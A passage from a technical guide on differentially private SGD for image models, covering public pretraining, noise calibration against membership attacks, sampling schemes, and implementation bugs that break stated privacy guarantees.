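Between ε = 8 and ε = 0.5, σ rises by a factor of 12 with the same number of steps, and accuracy falls by only 2.9 points. When training from scratch on CIFAR-10, raising σ by a factor of 4.3 lowered accuracy by 25 points. In the top row, σ is only moderately higher than at ε = 0.5, but the run has a tenth as many steps. The noise averaged over all updates is therefore 4.6 times as large, which explains the sharper drop to 77.6%.

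At ε = 8, this run has almost the same η as the runs from scratch because the dataset and privacy guarantee are the same. With the same total noise relative to each record, it reaches 86.7% accuracy, compared with 39.2% from scratch. The pretrained network already turns images into useful features, so private training only has to fit those features to ImageNet's labels. Training only one layer also means adding noise to far fewer parameters.

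Freezing the other layers also makes huge batches practical. De and colleagues did not alter the images during fine-tuning, so they could compute each image's features once, store them and reuse them in every pass.

They also tried a much smaller σ of 0.6, with batches of 1,024. Retraining the last layer of a 200-layer network pretrained on the smaller JFT-300M reached 79.9% accuracy at ε = 8. The same network reached 81.3% with batches of 262,144, σ = 9.1 and 4,000 steps. The second run had 15 times the noise multiplier but a seventeenth of the noise in each average gradient.

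The low σ wasted much of the small-batch run's privacy budget. The formula for η gives ε ≈ 3 for that run, but the accountant gives 8 because σ was far below 2. The large-batch run wastes almost none of its budget this way, although it needs about 800 passes over the data instead of 136. If stored features reduce the compute for those passes enough, the 1.4-point gain is well worth having. Otherwise, σ = 0.6 is a reasonable compromise.

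### Larger networks and chest X-rays

A year later, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, fine-tuned a network with 947 million parameters, again pretrained on JFT. The network reached 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 1 and 88.5% at ε = 8, which is 1.4 points below its accuracy when fine-tuned without privacy.

Their medical results are more useful to most developers because they used pretraining images that anyone can obtain. They pretrained a smaller network on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million everyday images, and fine-tuned it on two sets of chest X-rays, CheXpert (224,000 images) and MIMIC-CXR (377,000). The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random X-ray with a condition above a random one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

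| Dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Same network, no privacy | Best published, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 86.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 76.4% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 84.0% |

At ε = 8, private training scores 0.7 points lower than non-private training on CheXpert and 1.6 points lower on MIMIC-CXR. The gap to the best published results is larger, partly because those systems combine several models or first divide the X-ray into regions.

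Berrada and colleagues list four things that matter for private accuracy, in order of importance: a network that trains well without batch normalisation, much larger batches than usual, a carefully tuned σ, and parameter averaging. They did not need to tune the clipping norm carefully. Once a developer has chosen a suitable network and the largest batch their compute allows, σ is therefore the main privacy setting left to tune.

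They also checked whether private training harms some patients more than others, a common concern because noise and clipping can make it harder for a model to learn from small groups. On MIMIC-CXR, they compared groups by age, sex and race. On average, the gaps between groups were no wider at ε = 8 than without privacy, although results for the smallest groups varied more.

### Whether the pretraining data is really public

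The guarantee for a fine-tuned model covers only the fine-tuning images. Anything the network memorised during pretraining remains exposed, and a large web collection can contain photographs that people never meant to publish. JFT is also internal to Google, so outsiders cannot inspect it.

Overlap between the two datasets can be worse, because the network has already been trained without noise on any image that appears in both. For an earlier version of their paper, De and colleagues had removed copies of ImageNet's validation images from JFT-300M, but not copies of its training images. When they removed those too and repeated the experiments, several results improved. They think the cleaning also removed low-quality images.

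Another objection is that benchmark results depend on pretraining images that resemble the private ones. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* gives the example of pretraining on ImageNet and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which both show everyday objects. Hospitals may not find a public collection that resembles their scans.

Kurakin and colleagues pretrained on Places365, which contains 1.8 million images of landscapes and buildings but no animals, and fine-tuned on ImageNet at ε = 10. Their best run retrained the last layer and the last group of convolutional layers. It reached 47.9% accuracy, more than double their result from scratch but far below the results from pretraining on JFT. Retraining only the last layer reached at most 38.1%, and only 41.7% even without privacy. When the public images differ this much from the private ones, a developer has to train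 more of the network on private data, which increases the damage from noise.

The X-ray results are the best answer to this objection, because chest X-rays look nothing like ImageNet-21K's animals and household objects. They show that private fine-tuning can come close to non-private fine-tuning from the same starting point. But each set has over 200,000 X-rays, so the results are weak evidence of how well private fine-tuning would work for a hospital with a few thousand scans.

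*Rethinking Benchmarks* suggests reporting results separately for models with no public data, models pretrained on ImageNet, models pretrained on the web collection LAION-2B, and models with unrestricted pretraining. It also recommends testing a public model that has seen none of the private images, which amounts to ε = 0. That would be a useful check on the 77.6% result at ε = 0.1, because JFT-4B's 30,000 classes probably cover much of ImageNet.

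Pretraining on public data can work nearly as well as pretraining on JFT. On Places365, Berrada and colleagues' private model reached 58.2% accuracy at ε = 8 after pretraining on JFT and 56.6% after pretraining on the public ImageNet-21K.

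## Savings of 1 to 20 per cent in noise from better sampling and calibration

Public pretraining and larger batches can change a private model's accuracy by tens of points. After deciding on both, a developer can still lower σ a little by assigning records to steps in a way that leaks less or by calculating the required σ more precisely. In De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, each doubling of the averaged noise lowered accuracy by about 9 points. At that rate, a 1% cut in σ would raise accuracy by about 0.1 points, and a 20% cut would raise it by nearly 3.

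### Using every record the same number of times

Poisson sampling uses some records much more often than others. In a run of 176 steps with an average of three uses per record, about 5% of records never enter a batch and about 1% enter eight or more batches.

*Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification* (Dong, Chen and Ozgur, 2025) proposed balanced iteration subsampling, which removes this variation. For each record, the program picks exactly k of the T steps, with every set of k steps equally likely. One aim was to give each participant in federated learning the same amount of work. Batch sizes still vary, because the program picks the steps for each record independently.

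Dong and Özgür later proved that, in the limits of very low and very high noise, this scheme also leaks the least of all schemes that pick steps independently for each record and have the same average number of uses.

At very low noise, the attacker can see which steps used the record. If there were j of them, the privacy loss is close to

$$L\approx\frac{j}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\sqrt{j}\,z}{\sigma}+\log P,$$

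where z is a standard normal draw and P is the probability that the sampling scheme picks that particular set of steps. As σ falls, the first term grows fastest. Under Poisson sampling j varies, and the rare runs that use the record unusually often produce the largest losses, which determine δ. Fixing j at k removes this variation. Poisson sampling allows more possible sets of steps, which lowers log P on average, but that advantage does not grow as σ falls. More randomness in the sampling can therefore mean less privacy.

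The proof doesn't show how large the gain is at practical noise levels. With three uses in 176 steps and σ = 0.506, the first term is 5.9, but the last term is −13.7 because there are 893,200 ways to choose the three steps. The last term is far from negligible, so the size of the gain can only be found by computing it.

At high noise, the attacker cannot tell which steps used the record. The largest part of the privacy loss then depends only on the probability that each step uses the record, which is k/T under both schemes. Variation in the number of uses affects only a smaller term, which shrinks as 1/σ² while the main term shrinks as 1/σ, so the two schemes end up needing the same noise.

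Dong and Özgür's results follow this pattern.

| ε | Steps | Uses per record | σ with balanced sampling | Saving over Poisson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 176 | 3 | 0.506 | 9.6% |
| 8 | 391 | 5 | 0.521 | 8.0% |
| 3 | 391 | 5 | 0.740 | 4.1% |
| 8 | 3,906 | 50 | 0.774 | 3.6% |
| 8 | 2,468 | 202 | 2.53 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 2,000 | 655 | 8.83 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 205 | 27.9 | −0.7% |

The largest saving lowers σ from 0.560 to 0.506. In the rows with 2,468 and 2,000 steps, which match De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs at ε = 8, the saving is at most 1.2%. By the 9-point rule, that adds less than 0.2 points of accuracy, which is smaller than the 0.7-point difference between repeated runs of the smaller network. Balanced sampling therefore helps little when training an image model from scratch over hundreds of passes. It helps more in short runs that use each record only a few times, such as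 brief fine-tuning.

In such a run, the developer may do better to keep σ the same and get a stronger privacy guarantee. With 391 steps and five uses per record, σ = 0.566 gives ε = 8 under Poisson sampling. Interpolating between the two balanced-sampling values in the table suggests that the same σ gives an ε of a little over 6.

Dong and Özgür trained no models. They argue from earlier experiments that the choice between these schemes doesn't affect accuracy when σ and the average number of uses are the same. That is plausible, but any accuracy gain from balanced sampling is then only inferred from the lower σ.

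### Simulating the privacy loss

Looser accounting had hidden the advantage of balanced sampling. With the 2025 paper's Rényi analysis, the 176-step run needs σ = 0.588, which is more than Poisson sampling needs. A newer numerical accountant, which treats the run as k rounds with each example used once per round, lowers this to 0.521. But at high noise, balanced sampling under this accountant needs up to 20.5% more noise than Poisson sampling.

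An exact calculation has to add up one term for every possible set of steps. With five uses in 391 steps, there are 74 billion sets. Dong and Özgür instead simulate the attacker's T numbers many times and calculate the privacy loss of each simulated run. Each step t has a weight $w_t=e^{z_t/\sigma-1/(2\sigma^2)}$, which says how much likelier its number $z_t$ is if the step used the record. Let F(t, r) be the total weight of all the ways to place r uses in steps t to T. Step t either uses the record or doesn't, so

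$$F(t,r)=F(t+1,r)+w_t\,F(t+1,r-1).$$

Working backwards from the last step gives F(1, k) in about Tk operations. Dividing F(1, k) by the number of possible sets gives the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is the privacy loss.

The program needs the full calculation only for simulated runs whose loss might exceed ε. The loss cannot exceed k times the logarithm of the average weight. Computing this bound takes a single pass and rules out almost every run. Finding σ took 12 minutes to 12 hours per configuration on 16 to 32 processor cores.

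A simulated average can come out too low by chance, so Dong and Özgür set aside part of δ for that case. This safety margin explains the negative saving in the last row of the table. Without it, balanced and Poisson sampling both need σ = 27.7.

### A one-line limit on attack accuracy

Random allocation, which assigns each record to one of the M steps in every epoch, also fixes the number of uses but spreads them evenly over the run. In *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk prove that after E epochs no membership attack can be right more often than

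$$\frac12+\frac14\sqrt{\Big(1+\frac{e^{1/\sigma^2}-1}{M}\Big)^{E}-1}.$$

The derivation has three steps.

1. **One epoch.** The attacker has M numbers, one of which has mean 1/σ if the record was present. The likelihood ratio for the epoch is the average of the M weights $w_t$. If the record was absent, the weights are independent, with mean 1 and variance $e^{1/\sigma^2}-1$, so their average has variance $(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)/M$. Statisticians call this variance the chi-square divergence.
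2. **E epochs.** The program draws a new allocation for each epoch, so the likelihood ratio for the whole run, Λ, is a product of E independent ratios with mean 1. The average square of each ratio is 1 plus its variance, and the average squares of independent factors multiply. The variance of Λ is therefore $c=(1+(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)/M)^E-1$.
3. **Attack accuracy.** The best attack is right with probability ½ + ¼·𝔼|Λ − 1|, where the average is over runs without the record. An average distance from the mean cannot exceed the standard deviation, √c, which gives the formula.

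When c is above 1, a different inequality gives a tighter limit, ½ + ½·c/(1 + c). At c = 4, it gives 90% instead of the main formula's 100%. Both give 75% at c = 1, so a developer aiming for a limit below 75% needs only the main formula.

Suppose a developer wants to hold attack accuracy to 55% over 10 epochs of 100 steps. Under the formula, √c must be 0.2, so c = 0.04. The tenth root of 1.04 is 1.00393, so $(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)/100$ must equal 0.00393. Then $e^{1/\sigma^2}$ is 1.393, 1/σ² is 0.331, and σ is 1.737.

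### Removing the slack

The third step of the derivation is the loose one. For a bell curve, the average distance from the mean is only 80% of the standard deviation, so when Λ is close to a bell curve the formula overstates the attacker's advantage by about 25%. Ertan and van Dijk also give an exact expression for the best attack accuracy on the M numbers from each epoch:

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^\infty\frac{1-\mathrm{Re}\big[F(\tfrac12+iu)^E\big]}{u^2+\tfrac14}\,du.$$

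F(s) is the average of the s-th power of the one-epoch likelihood ratio when the record is absent. These averages multiply across epochs, as the average squares did. Together they describe the whole distribution of the ratio, whereas the formula uses only its variance.

In the worked example, the exact σ is 1.426, 18% less than the formula's 1.737. Across nine combinations of M and E, exact calibration needs 13.0% to 20.2% less noise than the formula. The saving is smallest at low σ, where a small change in noise has a large effect on leakage.

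The formula takes about a microsecond to evaluate. Finding the exact σ takes about ten seconds, and proving that it meets the target takes another one to eleven minutes. A numerical accountant that Feldman and Shenfeld published in 2026 came within 0.52% of the exact σ, but its searches took between 5.5 and 249 hours. With a faster setting, its searches took under 11 minutes but required up to 4.1% more noise.

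The earlier bell-curve formula for μ also works well here. With q = 1/M and T = EM, it gives σ = 1.429 in the worked example. The formula gets rare outcomes wrong, and these affect attack accuracy less than they affect ε, but the result still carries no guarantee.

### Accuracy with the formula and with the exact σ

Ertan and van Dijk trained two image models with attack accuracy limited to 55%. One was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The other was a single linear layer trained on features that a public ResNet-50 extracted from 35,000 CIFAR-100 images. Each accuracy below is an average of three runs. In each pair, the first number comes from the formula and the second from exact calibration.

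| Steps per epoch | Epochs | σ | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Linear layer, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.737 → 1.426 | 37.6% → 39.1% | 52.6% → 53.7% |
| 100 | 20 | 2.362 → 1.907 | 39.1% → 40.3% | 55.2% → 56.9% |
| 100 | 40 | 3.269 → 2.611 | 40.6% → 42.1% | 56.1% → 58.8% |
| 250 | 10 | 1.209 → 1.024 | 38.5% → 39.2% | 53.6% → 55.1% |
| 250 | 20 | 1.583 → 1.309 | 40.1% → 40.6% | 55.1% → 57.4% |
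| 250 | 40 | 2.135 → 1.733 | 41.0% → 42.4% | 54.2% → 57.6% |
| 500 | 10 | 0.959 → 0.834 | 38.7% → 39.4% | 52.3% → 54.2% |
| 500 | 20 | 1.209 → 1.026 | 40.2% → 40.7% | 53.1% → 55.9% |
| 500 | 40 | 1.583 → 1.310 | 41.3% → 43.0% | 50.0% → 54.0% |

Exact calibration improved accuracy in every row, by an average of 1.08 points for ResNet-18 and 2.38 points for the linear layer. Two text classifiers gained 0.43 and 1.58 points. Feldman and Shenfeld's accountant gave average accuracies within 0.06 points of those from the exact σ, so saving the last 0.5 per cent of noise makes no practical difference.

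These gains correspond to about 4 points per doubling of σ for ResNet-18 and 9 for the linear layer. The choice of M and E matters more. With exact calibration, the best and worst settings differ in accuracy by 3.9 points for ResNet-18 and 5.1 for the linear layer.

The training method matters even more. De and colleagues' smaller network reached 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, 14 percentage points above the best ResNet-18 result here. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact values of σ give an ε between 0.94 and 1.02.

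Exact calibration improves accuracy by giving up some privacy. The formula's σ protects records better than the developer asked for, limiting attacks to 53.9% rather than 55% and giving an ε of only 0.72 to 0.75. Giving up that extra protection is reasonable if 55% was the real target, but it raises ε. Balanced sampling reduces noise without changing ε.

Ertan and van Dijk repeated the comparison at other limits, using two of the nine settings for ResNet-18 and all nine for the linear layer.

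| Limit on attack accuracy | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Linear layer, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 16.3% → 18.0% | 6.1% → 8.6% |
| 52.5% | 33.8% → 35.8% | 41.8% → 46.6% |
| 55% | 38.9% → 39.9% | 53.6% → 56.0% |
| 60% | 41.6% → 42.5% | 58.6% → 59.7% |

Both models gained most at the 52.5% limit. At 60%, the noise was already low enough that reducing it further helped less. At 50.5%, neither model learned much with either σ.

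### How close real attacks come

Ertan and van Dijk ran their attack against 150 pairs of ResNet-18 models trained with σ = 1.737. The models in each pair differed only in whether the training set included a picture of a cat labelled "deer". The attacker saw one model at a time and correctly judged whether the picture had been included in 154 of 300 cases (51.3%). The exact limit on attack accuracy at that noise level is 53.9%. A second attack, which used an artificial image designed to be easy to detect, was right 51.0% of the time.

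Including the mislabelled cat image raised the attack's score in 97 of the 150 pairs. But the variation in the score between training runs was 62 times the average change, so an attacker who saw only one model could rarely tell whether the image had been included.

They also built a linear model for which the best possible attack is known. The target record produces the same gradient at every step and the other records produce none, so the finished model is the sum of the target's contributions and all the noise.

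| σ | Limit from the formula | Exact limit | Measured attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.039 | 55% | 53.9% | 53.3% ± 0.7 |
| 3.994 | 56.4% | 55.0% | 55.2% ± 0.9 |
| 1.561 | 70% | 63.7% | 61.3% ± 1.2 |

The first two measured accuracies match the exact limit within the margin of error. The model has only 16 parameters and does nothing useful, but the attacker saw only its final version. Keeping the intermediate updates secret therefore doesn't guarantee extra protection.

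### Choosing σ from an attack risk

A developer can also set a limit on attack accuracy when training uses Poisson sampling. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* shows how to do this without the usual conversion into ε, which leads to more noise than the limit requires.

For a single step without subsampling, limiting attack accuracy to 55% by way of ε requires ε = 0.2, which takes a σ of about 16 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This is about four times as much noise as needed, because the exact formula for attack accuracy after one step, Φ(1/(2σ)), gives 55% at σ = 4. For 10,000 steps with a sampling rate of 0.001, the paper found that calibrating directly to attack accuracy cut the noise by a factor of up to 3.5.

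Direct calibration starts from the privacy loss distribution, which numerical accountants already compute. The program uses the distributions with and without the record to work out the whole trade-off curve in about half a second. It repeats this for different values of σ until it finds the smallest one that meets the limit.

### The risk at low false positive rates

Limiting average accuracy can leave some people badly exposed. A limit of 55% would allow a procedure that publishes each record with probability 10%. DP-SGD doesn't publish records like this, but lowering σ from 16 to 4 in the one-step example still raises ε from 0.2 to 0.93.

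In the paper's worst case for this objection, attack accuracy is limited to 75%, and an attacker with a 10% false positive rate could catch about 30 percentage points more members than under the usual calibration. The increase is much smaller for Gaussian noise. In the one-step example, the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate rises from 1.2% to 1.9%.

For random allocation, the variance c separately limits the share of members an attacker can identify at a low false positive rate. At a false positive rate of α, that share is at most α + √(cα(1 − α)). In the nine training settings above, with the exact σ, it is at most 0.92% when α is 0.1%. The 55% limit on accuracy alone would allow 10.1%.

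*Attack-Aware Noise Calibration* recommends avoiding the problem by choosing a false positive rate α and the lowest acceptable false negative rate β. For a single unsampled step, the required noise is

$$\sigma=\frac{1}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)}.$$

If an attacker may catch at most 5% of members at a 1% false positive rate, calibrating σ directly to this limit gives 1.47. Converting the limit to ε first gives about 2.4. In the paper's simulations of full training runs, calibrating directly cut the noise by up to half.

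### What risk-based calibration adds to accuracy

The paper tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network on scattering features, trained for up to 100 epochs with batches of 8,192.

| σ | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 3.86 | 3.15 | 2.31 | 1.63 |

At σ = 10, converting from ε gives a guarantee that an attack with a 1% false positive rate catches at most 5.1% of members. The formula for μ gives the same limit at a σ of about 6. A developer who starts from the attack risk can therefore use 40% less noise, and the paper reports higher accuracy at the same risk on CIFAR-10. It also reports accuracy gains of as much as 18.3 points at equal risk for GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned to label sentences as positive or negative with σ between 0.57 and 0.75.

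Training at σ = 6 leaks the same amount of information however the developer chose that value. Only a developer who would otherwise have converted a risk into ε can save noise this way. De, Sander and their colleagues set ε directly in their image studies, so this saving is not available to them.

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to other attacks. If an attacker would succeed with probability b without seeing the model, seeing it raises that probability to at most 1 − f(b), where f is the trade-off curve. Hayes and colleagues' limit for a shortlist of n candidates is the case b = 1/n. The bound also covers attacks such as guessing a person's age group or finding a description that fits only one person in the dataset.

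Kulynych and colleagues found that, at equal risk from these attacks, their limits allow about 20% less noise than earlier methods. In a sentiment test with GPT-2, this reduction raised accuracy from 52% to 70%. The task has two classes, so 52% is barely better than guessing, and slightly less noise was enough for the model to start learning. The image models that Ertan and van Dijk trained were mostly learning already, and similar cuts in noise raised their accuracy by one to five points.

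## When the code does not match the privacy calculation

A privacy accountant does not check how the training code forms batches, clips gradients or scales updates. If the code does any of these differently from what the calculation assumes, the error in the stated ε can be far larger than any reduction from better sampling and calibration.

### Shuffled training reported as Poisson sampling

The most common mismatch is shuffling the training examples but calculating privacy as if the batches were drawn by Poisson sampling. This practice is as old as DP-SGD. Abadi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they shuffled for efficiency and assumed Poisson sampling because it made the analysis easier. Ponomareva and colleagues call the practice common but inaccurate, and *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) reports that state-of-the-art implementations often still do it. Poisson sampling is harder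 to implement because its batches vary in size, while some software and chips need inputs of a fixed shape. Drawing random records is also slow when the dataset doesn't fit in memory.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, by Lynn Chua and six colleagues at Google, gives a lower bound on how much shuffled training can leak in one epoch. Shuffled batches all have the same size, so the other records can reveal which batch contains the target. Suppose that gradients are single numbers between −1 and 1, that the target has gradient 1, and that all other records have gradient −1. Before noise, a batch of size B sums to −B without the target and −B + 2 with it. If a blank record with zero gradient replaces the target, that batch sums to −B + 1, so it still differs from the others.

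After adding B to every sum, the attacker has M noisy numbers, one per step. All have mean 0 except one, which has mean 2 if the target is present and 1 if it is not. The attacker guesses "present" when the largest number exceeds a threshold c. This happens with probability

$$P(c)=1-\Phi\!\Big(\frac{c-2}{\sigma}\Big)\Phi\!\Big(\frac c\sigma\Big)^{M-1}\quad\text{or}\quad Q(c)=1-\Phi\!\Big(\frac{c-1}{\sigma}\Big)\Phi\!\Big(\frac c\sigma\Big)^{M-1},$$

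with and without the target. For any threshold, δ must be at least P(c) − e^ε Q(c), and trying many thresholds gives the best limit. Under Poisson sampling, the other records join each batch independently of the target, so their sums give nothing away.

The table compares the two sampling methods over a single epoch.

| Steps | δ | σ | ε with Poisson sampling, at most | ε with shuffling, at least |
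|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.7 | 0.61 | 6.53 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 | 0.092 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 1.96 | 10.99 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 | 0.031 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.4 | 3.0 | 14.45 |

If a developer trains on shuffled data with σ = 0.5 for 10,000 steps and reports ε = 1.96, the true ε is at least 10.99. It would be 11.00 without shuffling, so shuffling adds almost no protection. At σ = 1.3, the reported value is still too low by a factor of eight or nine, but the lower limits on the true ε are all below 1, so the error matters less, at least for a single epoch.

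### Many epochs

A second paper, *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024), extended the limit to longer runs. Code that shuffles once and then keeps the same order leaks more than code that reshuffles each epoch, because the target returns to the same place every time and the attacker can average the noise. In this limit, E epochs at σ leak as much as one epoch at σ/√E, so 25 epochs at σ = 5 leak as much as one at σ = 1.

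For code that reshuffles every epoch, the variance argument behind the bell-curve formula gives a rough idea of the gap. With means of 2 and 1 in place of 1 and 0, it becomes

$$\mu\approx q\sqrt{T\big(e^{4/\sigma^2}-2e^{2/\sigma^2}+e^{1/\sigma^2}\big)}.$$

For long runs with many batches per epoch, this μ is higher than the Poisson value by 58% at σ = 2, 24% at σ = 3, 8% at σ = 5 and 2% at σ = 10. The gap is serious at low noise but negligible at the high noise multipliers used with very large batches.

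The CIFAR-10 run with σ = 3, batches of 4,096 and 2,500 steps has an ε of about 6.5 under Poisson sampling. If the code shuffles the data instead, ε is at least about 8 by this estimate, even after accounting for each epoch having only 12 batches. Getting back to 6.5 would take a σ of about 3.4, or 14% more noise. Balanced sampling saves only about 1% in a run like this.

### Accuracy at an equal guarantee

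Chua and colleagues also trained models with each kind of batch to predict which online advertisements people would click, using 46 million records. At the same σ, shuffled and Poisson-sampled training gave nearly the same accuracy, so someone who checks only the model's performance would see no harm in the usual shortcut.

When each method used the noise its own guarantee required, Poisson sampling did better at small ε. Shuffling did slightly better at large ε, where Poisson sampling needs more noise because it uses some records unusually often. The comparison favours shuffling because its σ was calculated from a lower bound on privacy leakage, so it may need more noise than it was given. The experiment used advertising data, so it can't show exactly how much accuracy image models would lose, but they would need the extra noise too.

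Their way of running Poisson sampling on a huge dataset avoids both random access and variable batch sizes:

1. For each record, the program draws the list of batches that the record will join.
2. It groups the records by batch, using software that spreads the work over many machines.
3. If a batch exceeds a fixed maximum, the program keeps a random selection. If a batch is too small, it adds dummy records with zero weight.

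Cutting oversized batches slightly weakens the privacy guarantee. If each batch exceeds the maximum with probability p, δ rises by at most Tp(1 + e^ε) over T training steps. *Scalable DP-SGD* sets the maximum high enough to keep this increase below a hundred-thousandth of δ. For an average batch of 1,024, the maximum was 1,328, so the program processes about 30% more slots than the average batch fills. For an average batch of 262,144, it processes under 2% more. Random allocation is another remedy, because it has its own privacy calculation.

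Some code shuffles the data only partially. A common TensorFlow loader fills a buffer with the first records in the file, picks one at random and replaces it with the next record. Unless the buffer holds the whole dataset, a record near the end of the file can't appear in an early batch. Neither calculation above covers this partial shuffling.

### Clipping groups instead of single examples

TensorFlow's documentation now warns developers against using *tf_privacy.compute_dp_sgd_privacy*, a function that computes ε from the training settings. It says that the function assumes Poisson sampling, which is "rarely used in practice", and ignores that sensitivity doubles when the code uses microbatches.

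Microbatches are small groups of examples within a batch. To save computation, the code clips each group's average gradient instead of every example's gradient. Changing one example can then change the sum of the clipped averages by 2C. Suppose the other examples in a group have an average gradient that clips to length C in one direction. One example with a large enough gradient in the opposite direction can reverse the group's average, which then clips to length C in that opposite direction.

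The noise still has standard deviation σC, but it now has to hide a change of 2C, so the effective noise multiplier is σ/2. If a developer sets σ = 1 and expects the best attack on a single unsampled step to be right 69% of the time, it will be right 84% of the time.

In Dong and Özgür's run with 3,906 steps and 50 uses per record, ε = 3 requires σ = 1.32. Half that noise, σ = 0.66, is too little even for ε = 8. For the CIFAR-10 run at σ = 3, the formula for μ gives an ε of about 17 instead of 6.5.

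Using groups of one example avoids the problem. Yousefpour, Shilov and colleagues (2021) built Meta's Opacus library to compute a separate gradient for each example efficiently, so its users don't need larger groups.

### Dividing by a number that depends on the data

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that dividing the noisy sum by the batch size weakens the guarantee. The standard reply, that calculations on an already private result can't leak anything more, holds only if those calculations don't use the private data again.

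Wang and colleagues compare a dataset of N records with one of N + 1 and hold the sampling rate q fixed. If the code divides by the expected batch size, it divides by Nq for the smaller dataset and (N + 1)q for the larger, so the final update has slightly less noise for the larger dataset. An attacker can look for that difference without measuring the target's gradient.

A large network makes the difference easier to see, because every parameter receives its own noise. With n parameters, the attacker can estimate the noise's standard deviation to within a fraction of about 1/√(2n), and the two cases differ by a fraction of about 1/N. If the other records' gradients don't get in the way, which the worst case allows, T steps leak roughly

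$$\mu\approx\frac{\sqrt{2nT}}{N}.$$

This doesn't depend on σ. Adding noise can't hide the difference, because the size of the noise itself reveals the dataset. For 60,000 images and 2,500 steps, the division alone would give μ of about 1.4 for a network with 1.49 million parameters and about 0.2 for one with 26,010.

If the developer chooses a batch size of 4,096 in advance and always divides by 4,096, anyone who sees the result can multiply by 4,096 to recover the noisy sum, so the division reveals nothing extra. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues also treat dividing by the same number on both datasets as harmless. Their objection therefore applies to code that calculates the divisor from private data, not to DP-SGD in general.

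Whether the divisor changes also depends on the definition of neighbouring datasets:

| Difference between the datasets | Largest change in the clipped sum | Does N change? | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record added or removed | C | Yes | Abadi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues |
| One record replaced by a blank | C | No | Chua and colleagues, Dong and Özgür |
| One record replaced by another | 2C | No | Bok |

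Chua and colleagues replaced a record with a blank rather than adding or removing one, because shuffling can't split a dataset into the same equal batches after its size changes. With Poisson sampling, replacing a record with a blank gives the same privacy guarantee as removing it, provided that the sampling rate q and the number dividing the summed gradients stay fixed. Dividing by Nq doesn't weaken the guarantee when the number of records, N, is public and both datasets have N records.

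Dividing by the number of records actually drawn is a separate mistake, which Chua and colleagues warn against in a footnote. It may do little damage with large datasets, because that number varies randomly anyway and one extra record hardly changes its distribution. Wang and colleagues' curve for this version stayed close to the claimed guarantee on 60,000 images.

### Leakage in Opacus-based code

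Wang and colleagues audited four published methods: DPSUR, DP-FETA, PrivImage, and Tramèr and Boneh's image classifiers. In all four, a single training step leaked more than the claimed guarantee allowed. But the audit used datasets of only four and five records. Dividing by 5q instead of 4q shrinks the noise by 20%, a difference that is easy to detect in models with tens of thousands of parameters or more.

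Wang and colleagues also chose σ = 10, which makes the claimed guarantee strong but does not change the leak from the divisor. For the three methods that use Opacus, they ran a version of the library that matched each paper's description, not the version the paper's code used. These audits show that the flaw is real, but they don't measure how much a model trained on 50,000 images leaks. For larger datasets, the researchers rely on theoretical curves.

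According to a review of the code, Opacus versions 0.12 and 0.13 divide by the actual batch size, versions 0.14 and 0.15 divide by the expected batch size, and versions 1.0 to 1.5.4 divide by the expected size rounded down to a whole number. Rounding makes the divisor identical for most neighbouring datasets but increases the difference for the rest. At q = 0.01, 50,000 images give a divisor of 500 and 49,999 give 499, a difference of one part in 500. Without rounding, the difference would be one part in 50,000. The larger difference occurs when one image is removed from a dataset that divides evenly into batches.

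Tudor Cebere had reported a related problem to the Opacus project in 2023. On a small dataset, the library's accountant gave ε of about 1.2, while an audit measured about 2.5. The accounting looked tight for large datasets, but that audit used few parameters, which makes a change in the noise hard to detect. Opacus's maintainers do not appear to have replied publicly to Wang and colleagues' paper. In Opacus 1.5.4, a developer can avoid the automatic division by setting `loss_reduction` to "sum", and then either divide by a constant or include that constant in the step size.

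### A cheaper test for such faults

Auditing with attacks takes many runs and doesn't locate the fault. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, offer a quicker test. It runs the code on one dataset and records every noisy result. It then runs the code on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, replacing the new noisy results with the recorded ones. Any remaining difference outside the noisy steps must come from the private data.

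The test would catch the divisor changing from 500 to 499 if the developer marked the divisor as a value to check. It also measures how much the input to each noisy step changes between two datasets, so a suitable pair would expose the doubled sensitivity of microbatches. It would probably miss shuffling, because every step can be correct while only the accountant's assumption about the batches is wrong.

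Cebere and colleagues found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus. They stopped at the first bug in each implementation they tested, so there may be more.

### What to report beside σ

Another researcher can check a guarantee only if the developer reports these details along with σ:

- ε and δ, the dataset size, the sampling rate and the number of steps.
- How the code actually formed its batches, including any limit on batch size and, for shuffling, how often it reshuffled and whether the buffer held the whole dataset.
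- Whether it clipped each example's gradient or the average of a group.
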